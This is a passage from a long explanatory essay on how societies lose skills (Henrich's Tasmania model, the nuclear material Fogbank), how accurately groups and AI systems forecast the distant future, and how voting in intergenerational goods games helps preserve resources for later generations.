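The model is deliberately simple. The psychologist Alex Mesoudi, whose tutorial *Model 9* reproduces these results by simulation, notes that skill in the model rises or falls forever, which is unrealistic. He suggests letting the copying loss grow as a skill becomes more advanced and so harder to learn, which would slow progress.

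### Did this happen in Tasmania?

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, he writes, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and barbed spears.

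Some of the missing skills had probably once existed on the island. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by 15 to one 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones vanish from the island's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, although one researcher thinks the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Meanwhile, some stone tools became finer. The model predicts this mixture of gains and losses when a population of learners shrinks.

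To estimate the number of learners, Henrich started from about 4,000 islanders. He left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gave 1,000, or 800 without older people. But nobody had measured α or β for making a net or a bone tool, so the ratios of 7 and 9 are only illustrations.

The model may also explain why lost skills didn't return. Henrich argues that a gifted islander might have reinvented a lost skill, but that the same copying losses would have eliminated it again. He cites similar losses elsewhere, including in the Torres Islands in the Pacific. The first settlers there must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century the islanders had only flimsy bamboo craft that were useless for fishing.

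The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that climate and the effort of practising a skill could explain simple toolkits. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that every learner could find the best teacher on the island. Henrich replied that this assumption works against his own conclusion, because skills are lost more easily when learners can't find the best teacher. To test the role of climate, he counted the parts in each foraging society's most complex food-getting tools. Climate accounted for half of the variation between societies, but predicted a score of 27.4 for Tasmania, which scored 7. The isolated Tiwi islands, off northern Australia, scored 6 against a predicted 14.6. Groote Eylandt, which had the same climate but stayed in contact with the mainland, scored close to its prediction. The Andaman Islands fit less well because they scored above their prediction. Henrich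 could only suggest that the islanders had enough contact with Asia to explain this, and he admitted that the evidence was thin.

Ryan Baldini (2015) pointed out that the original model treats the whole population as one social network. If each learner instead copies the most skilled of a few dozen acquaintances, adding thousands of strangers to the population usually makes little difference to the level of skill the population can sustain. The number of acquaintances and the accuracy of copying matter more.

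Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the model and its application. They cited studies suggesting that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, in which case population size has no effect. They also argued that a group can make up for having fewer gifted learners by practising more. They wrote that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing it on something rough, and the islanders kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which are harder to make. Only two of eight studies that also considered other explanations found that larger populations had more complex culture.

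Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is noticeably better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If only a fifth of learning comes from the best person, the model's gains and losses happen at a fifth of the speed, but the break-even number stays the same. Henrich and colleagues also objected that the negative studies counted the members of each society, when they should have counted everyone who shares information, including across borders. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

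If bone points are the only known loss, and were easy to make, the case that inspired Henrich's model is a poor example of it. The mechanism has better support. Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments by four research groups in which larger groups did better. In one, people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the designs deteriorated less often in larger groups. However, many of these experiments let people combine ideas from several teachers, which Henrich's model doesn't include.

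Evidence from real toolkits is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more varied and complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population density does. These explanations are compatible because the risk of hunger can give people a reason to develop better tools, while the number of learners limits which tools they can keep.

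### Why some groups should stay partly separate

Connecting more people helps preserve a skill, but can make it harder to invent something new. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* (Moser and Smaldino, 2023) describes a potion-mixing game that Derex and the anthropologist Robert Boyd used to show this. Players start with six ingredients and combine them into better ones along two separate paths. The best potion requires the final products of both. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each round. In others, players worked in pairs and changed partners after several rounds. Only these partly connected groups completed both paths and made the best potion.

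In fully connected groups, an early success on one path tends to draw everyone onto it, and the group then never develops the other ingredient it will need. Zollman's simulated researchers had a similar problem when an unlucky result spread too quickly, but here the news that spreads is accurate, because the first path does produce good potions. A society facing an unknown future has the same reason to keep several ways of farming or building, since it can't tell which of them it will later want to combine. The game's designers built the need to combine paths into the task, so the result doesn't apply to problems that a single line of improvement can solve.

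Later simulations qualify the result. Cantor, Chimento and colleagues compared several network structures in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021). Fully connected networks were about 65% slower to combine the two paths than random, partly connected ones, on the researchers' logarithmic measure of time. But no structure was best for every population size and number of connections. Networks made up of tight clusters often combined discoveries well but spread them poorly, which made the discoveries more likely to die out. Moser and Smaldino found that less connected networks succeeded sooner but had larger gaps between their best and worst performers.

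Derex and Mesoudi suggest that the ideal amount of contact between communities may depend on the skill. A potter can pick up a glaze recipe from a passing trader, but learning to throw a pot takes months beside someone who can already do it. Loose links may therefore be enough to spread recipes, while difficult crafts need close, repeated contact.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Societies with large archives can lose skills too. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put into words, and perhaps could not.

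MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs to predict how a bomb would behave, but the programs simplified the physics, so designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. They developed it over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test explosions. The United States suspended those tests in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, this judgement would disappear as the designers retired, even if every document survived. A later government that wanted new bombs would have to reinvent part of the craft.

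The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it, yet each country needed several years to build its own. Copying should have been much quicker if written designs were enough, which suggests that building a bomb also takes skill. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of skill, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, which is slow however good the designers are. Reinventing the bomb would also be easier than inventing it, since everyone now knows it can work.

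In the 2000s the United States set out to refurbish an old warhead and needed Fogbank, a classified material it had last made in the 1980s and no longer knew how to make. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material was not right. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original recipe had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, which modern purification removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of what they knew would have left out that fact.

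Like the manioc cooks, Fogbank's makers followed a procedure that worked for reasons they didn't know. Their ignorance did no harm as long as they repeated the procedure with the same materials. Problems began when production stopped and somebody had to restart it from a description.

### Does selection look ahead?

Inherited practices can prepare people for a future they didn't foresee when that future resembles the past. The manioc cook protects her children from an illness that she can't predict. She inherited a safe method because earlier cooks who prepared the root in other ways were less healthy or less often copied. None of these practices requires anyone to picture a distant future. The Balinese temples plan the next planting, and a master archer trains the next class.

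How well this works depends on how often the danger returns. In a simple model with a large number of villages, some have a custom that fully protects them from a disaster. Each year the disaster destroys a fraction h of the unprotected villages, and settlers from randomly chosen surviving villages replace them, bringing their own customs. Each year a fraction d of the protected villages also give up the custom because it is a nuisance. If x is the share of villages with the custom, its yearly gain is h(1 − x)x and its yearly loss is dx. These balance when x = 1 − d/h. If d is at least h, the custom dies out.

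| How often disaster strikes a village | Share keeping the custom if 1% abandon it each year | Share if 0.1% abandon it each year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 30 years | 70% | 97% |
| Once in 50 years | 50% | 95% |
| Once in 150 years | 0% | 85% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0% | 0% |

Selection can therefore maintain protection against a rare disaster only if people abandon the custom less often than the disaster strikes. The builders who returned to Bohemian riversides about 25 years after a flood gave up their caution much too quickly to meet this condition. The calculation also overstates what selection can do, because it assumes that disasters strike villages one at a time. A disaster that destroyed the whole region would leave no protected neighbours to resettle it unless the custom was already common.

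People who keep a custom for 150 years without seeing its benefit will probably keep it after it stops working, like villagers who go on obeying a warning stone after the coast has changed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it.

Passing on reasons has its own risk. The wheel experiment showed that a partly correct theory can discourage people from trying things it leaves out. For familiar problems such as rice pests, a community may do better to trust a practice that has survived many seasons than an official's new theory. But if a danger is new, or comes once in a thousand years, someone has to predict it.

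## How far ahead can groups forecast?

Researchers have good evidence that groups can forecast events a few months away, a little evidence about events 25 years away, and almost none about events more than a lifetime away. People learn to forecast by finding out whether they were right, and nobody can check a forecast for 2150 in time to learn from it. Still, some methods that make short-term forecasts accurate should help with long-term ones. The simplest is to average several people's guesses.

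### Why averaging helps

Suppose three engineers guess how far the next great flood will rise above the quay. They say 80, 90 and 130 centimetres, and the answer turns out to be 110. Their average, 100, is closer than any of the three guesses. An identity shows where the improvement comes from:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses.

The engineers' squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 566.7. The variance, or average squared distance of the guesses from their mean, is 466.7. The difference is 100, the square of the crowd's 10-centimetre error. The identity holds for any set of guesses because each person's error is the crowd's error plus that person's distance from the crowd's mean. Those distances add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when the errors are squared and averaged.

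The crowd's squared error is therefore never larger than its members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. But the crowd can still be badly wrong, because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but doesn't remove a bias that all the members share. If each engineer had guessed 30 centimetres lower, the variance would be the same, but the crowd's squared error would rise to 1,600. The average would be 40 centimetres too low, although one engineer was only 10 centimetres out.

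A bigger crowd doesn't help with that. If everyone shares a bias b, and their other errors are independent with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the average of n guesses is

b² + s²/n.

If forecasters share a bias of 30 and their individual errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 20, the expected squared error is 1,300 for one person's forecast, 940 for the average of ten and just over 900 for the average of a thousand, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias. Shared bias is probably a large part of the error in long-range forecasts, because the forecasters have lived through the same decades and read many of the same books.

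### Should forecasters see one another's guesses?

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's guesses, or no information about the others' answers.

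When students saw other people's guesses, their own guesses moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of guesses. The identity implies that if the variance falls and the crowd's error stays the same, individual guesses must have improved on average, so the students themselves benefited from the information. But someone who asks the group for advice may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

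Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They randomly assigned people to networks where everyone had equal influence, networks with one dominant person, or a control group. Seeing others' guesses made the group's estimate more accurate in the equal networks and less accurate in the centralised ones.

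When people revise their guesses after seeing the group's average, the new average can be more accurate. One explanation is that people who are nearly right tend to revise less. Suppose three engineers' guesses average 100, which is too low. If the one who guessed 80 is unsure and moves to 100, while the other two don't move, the new average is 106.7, closer to the truth. But if that engineer is the boss and stays at 80, and the others move halfway towards 80, the average drops to 90.

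The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, since Lorenz and colleagues found that the guesses became less diverse, not that their average became less accurate. Their questions also produced some wild guesses. The true number of murders was 198, but the plain average of the first guesses was 838. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives extreme guesses less weight, was 174. Students who saw the group's average therefore often saw a poor estimate.

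Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that no network is best for every question, because the effect of influence depends heavily on how the first guesses are distributed. Equal influence worked better when the guesses were spread fairly evenly around their middle. When a few guesses were far too high, groups did better if some people had more influence than others, because a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be the one with the wild guess. A council can keep its members' first, private guesses on file so that later readers know how much the members disagreed.

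### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments show how well people predict real events. Organisers usually grade each probability with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

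The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s, mostly for one to five years ahead. Experts forecasting in their own fields struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader.

Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions such as whether a president would leave office by a certain date, and updated them as news came in. Most questions resolved within a year. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without a short training course in probability. Training helped, and teams consistently beat individuals, as reported in *Not So Fast* by Good Judgment, the company that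 grew out of the project. Each year the researchers moved the top 2% into elite teams. These "superforecasters" mostly kept their lead the following year, so luck can't explain all of their success.

Besides averaging forecasts, the project gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast further from 50%. The right way to combine forecasts depends on the evidence behind them. Suppose three people start from even odds and each arrives at 70%. If each found a different, independent piece of evidence, the odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If all three read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70%.

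### What experts in 1997 knew about 2022

Tetlock asked some experts to forecast as far as 25 years ahead, a span over which few people expected anyone to show skill. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country.

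The table compares Brier scores with those of a baseline that gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change occurred. That share is known only in hindsight, so the baseline is hard to beat.

| Subject | Years ahead | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
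| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists could forecast nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead. Over that period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Their warnings were also more reliable than those of non-specialists, with 23% of their forecasts above 50% proving wrong, against 45% for non-specialists. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that the specialists' 25-year forecasts rank a random country that went nuclear above a random one that did not about 97% of the time.

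Border changes were harder to predict. Specialists did no better than other forecasters, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with the time horizon. Both groups still did slightly better than the baseline at 25 years.

These results show that 25-year political forecasting is possible, but not that it is generally reliable. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period calm. The nuclear result also depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. In 1997, one expert wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. That was excellent judgement, but a study of three other countries might give a different result.

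The forecasters also underestimated how quickly risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Forecasters whose five-year estimates were 10% or more usually gave 25-year estimates below what this formula implies. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave estimates closest to the formula's result.

### Surprised by AI and by hydrogen

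In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, some as far off as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved so far.

Participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million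 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Because one technology moved faster than expected and the others more slowly, a planner can't correct for these errors by always assuming more change or always less. The errors were also widely shared, so averaging the forecasts could not have removed them.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, the results don't show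 that forecasters should replace a trend line for 50-year forecasts, since they didn't beat one over about two years.

In this tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so their short-term records were little help in deciding whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists.

A good forecasting record is especially weak evidence of skill at predicting catastrophes. In 1997, Tetlock's proliferation specialists put the risk of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had broken out, and nobody knows how close it came. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring here because it penalizes a confident miss much more than Brier scoring does. If a war happens, forecasters who gave it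 1% and 10% get fairly similar Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.81, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 2.3.

### Betting on 2050

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract sells for 20 cents, traders as a group seem to think the event has about a 20% chance. Anyone who knows better can profit by trading, and their trades make the price more accurate.

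This works poorly for distant events because traders' money is tied up until the question resolves. Suppose the price is 20 cents but a well-informed trader knows that the real chance is 10%. She can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, for 80 cents and expect 90 cents back. That is a 12.5% gain if the question resolves in a year. Over 25 years it is less than 0.5% a year, while a bond paying 4% would turn her 80 cents into $2.13. At that interest rate, and if the market pays no interest on her stake, she has no reason to trade at any price between about 4 and 66 cents. The price could therefore stay far from the real chance for decades without anyone correcting it.

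An exchange can pay interest on stakes, which removes most of this problem. But the trader's extra gain is still small for 25 years of risk, including the risk that the exchange closes, so she has little reason to do the research.

Someone also has to judge whether a forecast was right. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into old long-range forecasts, points out that many are too vague to judge, and that an agency may have stopped measuring the relevant quantity by the time a forecast falls due. Even short-term questions cause disputes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets constantly game their resolution criteria. A contract about whether a country "exists" in 2100 would leave a lot of room for legal dispute over what that word means.

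Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, propose several ways to reward forecasters before a distant question resolves:

- Interim indicators: someone forecasting sea level in 2050 also forecasts it for 2030, and gets an early score.
- Peer prediction: forecasters earn rewards according to how their answers relate to other people's.
- Marking to market: forecasters gain or lose as the market price moves, without waiting for the event.

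The interim indicators seem the most promising because they are based on facts, although an accurate forecast for 2030 may be weak evidence of accuracy about 2050 if conditions change in between. The other two methods reward forecasters for anticipating what others will believe, so if everyone shares a bias, a forecaster who shares it will score well. Zhang and colleagues accept that such scores are provisional and want the platform to label them that way.

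### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about the near future. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal cup on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first time.

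Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

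Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench result. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat market prices. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. These complaints about the benchmark are reasonable, but humans and AI systems also performed about equally well in the Metaculus comparison, which uses current human forecasts.

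All these contests cover weeks or months. ForecastBench ranks a system about 50 days after it submits forecasts, and the Metaculus comparisons run by the season. Nobody has scored an AI system's 25-year forecast made before the event. Asking a current system to forecast 2022 from the viewpoint of 1997 wouldn't be a fair test, because its training text covers what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend not to know an outcome. Researchers could test a model trained only on text from before 1997, though they would have to exclude all later text.

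AI makes forecasts much cheaper. A council could get hundreds of them every year, on questions too local for any prediction market. But if the forecasts come from a few similar models, they will probably share biases, and averaging them will help less than averaging the same number of independent forecasts.

### Temperature, borders and inventions

Groups can forecast some things much further ahead because the processes behind them are stable and well understood. Babylonian scribes could predict Jupiter's movements from observations made 83 years earlier because its cycles hardly change. Demographers can estimate how many people will be over 70 in 2090 because nearly all of them have already been born.

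Global temperature is a mixed case. Weather becomes unpredictable within weeks, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow. The average temperature over decades depends much less on those details and much more on how much heat the atmosphere traps. To a good approximation, the eventual warming from an increase in carbon dioxide is

S × log₂(C / C₀),

where C₀ and C are the old and new concentrations and S is the warming from a doubling, probably between 2.5 and 4°C. A rise from 420 to 560 parts per million would eventually add between about 1.0 and 1.7°C.

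Such calculations have a good record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with those temperatures. The number rose to 14 when the researchers corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate, which suggests that some of the mismatches came from predicting human activity rather than from the physics.

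A climate projection estimates the warming that would follow if emissions took a certain path. The path they actually take depends on elections, prices and inventions, which no equation predicts as reliably as the warming. Political events can also depend on one person's decision. Borders that have been stable for 50 years may be unlikely to change in the next 25, but a war can redraw several at once. New technology may be even harder to forecast, because someone who could describe a future invention in detail would already have done much of the work of inventing it.

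### What a planner can use

A planner should start with the base rate or the current trend, and ask anyone who predicts something different to explain why. In the 2022 tournament, that starting point was at least as accurate as most forecasters' predictions. It fails when the trend changes, so it also helps to ask what would change it.

Rankings are more useful than predicted dates. A government in 1997 that could closely watch only five possible nuclear powers would have done well to choose the five that specialists ranked most likely, even though nobody could tell it what year any of them would test a weapon. Similarly, a water authority can learn which of its dams is most likely to fail first without learning when it will fail.

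Long-range forecasts are also more useful when each part is forecast separately. Suppose a council is planning a sea wall for 2100. For a given path of emissions, it can get a range of sea levels based on physics. Its guess at which path the world will follow will be much rougher, and it can hardly predict what the lower town will be worth by then or what walls will cost to build. A single "most likely" height would hide these differences in reliability. The council would do better to choose foundations that suit most of the range and leave the final height to its successors. It should also record its forecast, and the measurements that would show it was wrong, so that they can check it.

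## What makes people leave resources for those who come after them?

Even an accurate forecast won't build a sea wall whose benefits go mostly to people not yet born. Someone alive has to pay for it. People often make sacrifices for their neighbours because they expect something back. Suppose two neighbours can do each other a favour whenever they meet. A favour costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, and after each meeting there is a probability w that they will meet again. If each stops helping once the other does, it pays to keep helping when

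wb > c.

Reciprocity can't explain why people leave resources for distant generations, because a person born in 2150 can't return a favour from the 2020s or punish anyone for refusing it. *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost* describes this as the special difficulty of altruism towards later generations. Any reward has to come from the giver's own satisfaction or from other living people, for instance as a good reputation.

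Cooperation is hard to sustain even among people who are alive at the same time. In a public goods game, each member of a small group decides how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, and whoever gives least earns most. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), people typically contribute about half their money in a single round, but contributions fall over repeated rounds, and the decline was similar across 15 countries. Many players are conditional cooperators, who are willing to give as long as others do but stop once they notice that some people are giving little.

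### Five players and a pool

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Intergenerational Goods Game, in which the people who make the sacrifice never receive the benefit. Each generation consists of five players who share a pool of 100 units, and each player can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer between them, the pool refills for five new players. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow, so a game lasts five generations on average. A pool that every generation preserves yields an average of 250 units, compared with 100 if the first generation empties it.

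The researchers recruited Americans online and started 20 pools in which everyone chose freely. Most players (68%) cooperated by taking ten units or fewer. Yet of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a full pool, and that number fell to two in the third generation and zero in the fourth. In most groups, a minority of greedy players had emptied the pool.

In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

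Suppose five players want to take 7, 10, 10, 14 and 20 units. If they choose freely, they take 61 and destroy the pool. If they vote, each gets the median request of 10, so they take 50 in total and the pool refills. The player who wanted 20 has no more influence on the result than if she had asked for 11.

The vote can also change what people ask for. Perhaps the player who wanted 14 is a conditional cooperator, who would gladly take ten if that saved the pool. When everyone chooses freely, he may think that all four of the others must also hold back to save it. If he gives each of them a 70% chance of doing so, there is only a 24% chance that all four will, and he may decide that his sacrifice would be wasted. With a vote, he needs at least two of the four to agree with him, which has a 92% chance. He also can't end up with less than his greedier neighbours, because everyone gets the same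 amount.

The share of players who cooperated rose from 68% under free choice to 88% under voting. The table shows the chance that a pool survives one generation if cooperators always want 10 units and everyone else wants 20.

| Share of players who cooperate | Free choice (all five must cooperate) | Median vote (three must cooperate) |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

The voting rule accounts for most of the improvement in a pool's chance of surviving a single generation. But with the rule alone, an 81% chance of surviving each generation gives only a 35% chance of surviving five. The extra cooperation raises the five-generation chance to 93%, so a pool needs both effects to be likely to last.

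A median vote protects the pool in the Intergenerational Goods Game only if most players already want to leave something behind, because a selfish player should always vote to take 20. In an ordinary public goods game, by contrast, even selfish players should vote for everyone to contribute, since they share in the benefits.

The vote also has to bind everyone. In a further 20 games, three players followed a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. In 14 of these games, the first generation preserved the pool. But when Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games from the players' decisions, only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players. These figures correspond to survival rates of roughly 75% and 99% per generation, so a vote that binds only some people would be unlikely to sustain a project that has to last for centuries.

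The full vote worked better than free choice under harder conditions. The researchers lowered the chance of another generation to 70% or 60% in some games, and in others cut the amount players could safely take to 40 or 30 units. Depending on the version, between 71% and 94% of generations left a full pool under the full vote, compared with 6% under free choice.

### Indifference or distrust?

A player who empties the pool may not care about later players, or may care but expect someone else to empty it anyway. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by letting some people decide alone. The researchers offered visitors to a science festival in Montpellier a pool of 60 units that would refill if a generation took 30 or fewer. Some generations had one person and others had three. The payment per unit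 was adjusted so that a fair share was worth the same to each player.

Of the people who decided alone as the first generation, 98% preserved the pool, but in groups of three, only 70% of people took a fair share or less. A group of three preserves the pool only if all its members hold back, or if one takes less than a fair share to make up for another who takes more. Some people did take less, so the groups' pools lasted longer than expected from the 70% figure, but not nearly as long as pools with a single decision-maker.

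Indifference to the future therefore can't explain most of the failures. Distrust of the other players is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't ask people what they expected others to do. Possibly, they suggest, a person in a group can tell herself that the others will save the pool, an excuse that someone acting alone doesn't have. Visitors to a science festival may care more about the environment than most people.

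If the problem arises among living people, they may be able to fix it by penalising one another. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) gave each member of a three-person group €10. The next group would receive money only if the three gave up at least €15 between them. Without punishment, 5 of 17 first groups passed the game on, and none of the 17 games reached the fourth and last group. In other games, players could pay to reduce another member's earnings after seeing what everyone had given up. Ten of 18 first groups then passed the game on, and three games reached the end. Punishment helped, but much less than voting had in the original experiment. It also requires people to spend their own money to punish someone who hasn't harmed them.

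### When nobody knows the limit

Fishing villages rarely know exactly how much they can catch before the stock collapses. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) told some players only that the limit was between 30 and 50 units, when it was actually 40. With voting, 84.6% of generations that received a full pool passed one on, compared with 23.1% without it. When players knew the limit, the figures were 87.5% with voting and 16.7% without.

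The experiment had only ten pools in each condition, so the researchers also simulated many more groups by reshuffling the players' decisions. They then applied the median rule to decisions people had made without a vote, which shows how much of the improvement comes from the rule alone.

| | Pools refilled, known limit | Pools refilled, uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 19% | 8% |
| The same choices, counted by the median rule | 33% | 56% |
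| Real vote | 90% | 78% |

Voting worked mainly by changing what players asked for when they knew the limit, but the rule for counting votes mattered more when they didn't. Uncertainty made some players very cautious and others greedy, and the median doesn't depend on how extreme the greedy requests are.

Voters also asked for about three units less than non-voters who expected the same of their fellow players. Balmford and colleagues conclude that voting itself encourages cooperation. One reason may be that voting to save the pool rarely changes what a player receives. If 88% of players cooperate, as in the 2014 experiment, the other four votes will be evenly split only about 7% of the time. Otherwise, her vote doesn't change what anyone receives. This may be a useful feature of voting, but it means votes overstate how much people would give up if the decision were theirs alone.

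### When the majority or its representatives are selfish

Voting does little for future generations if most voters prefer their own gain. In *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, Katsuki and Hizen (2020) had groups of three Japanese students choose whether to share 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Each time a group took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group, through six generations. Under ordinary majority voting, groups chose the smaller sum only about 9% of the time. Giving one or all members an extra vote on behalf of later groups raised this only to 15% or 17%, because members used only about half of the extra votes to support the smaller sum.

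Katsuki and Hizen suggest that their game is harder than the one with the pool because one selfish choice doesn't ruin everything, which makes it easier to excuse, and because there is no compromise between the two options. Many real decisions resemble their game. A council that skips a year of maintenance on its wall leaves the next council only slightly worse off, and the next council can do the same. Groups can also decide by discussion instead of voting. In an earlier study of the same game, groups that talked face to face chose the smaller sum 28% of the time, and 60% of the time if one member spoke for later generations.

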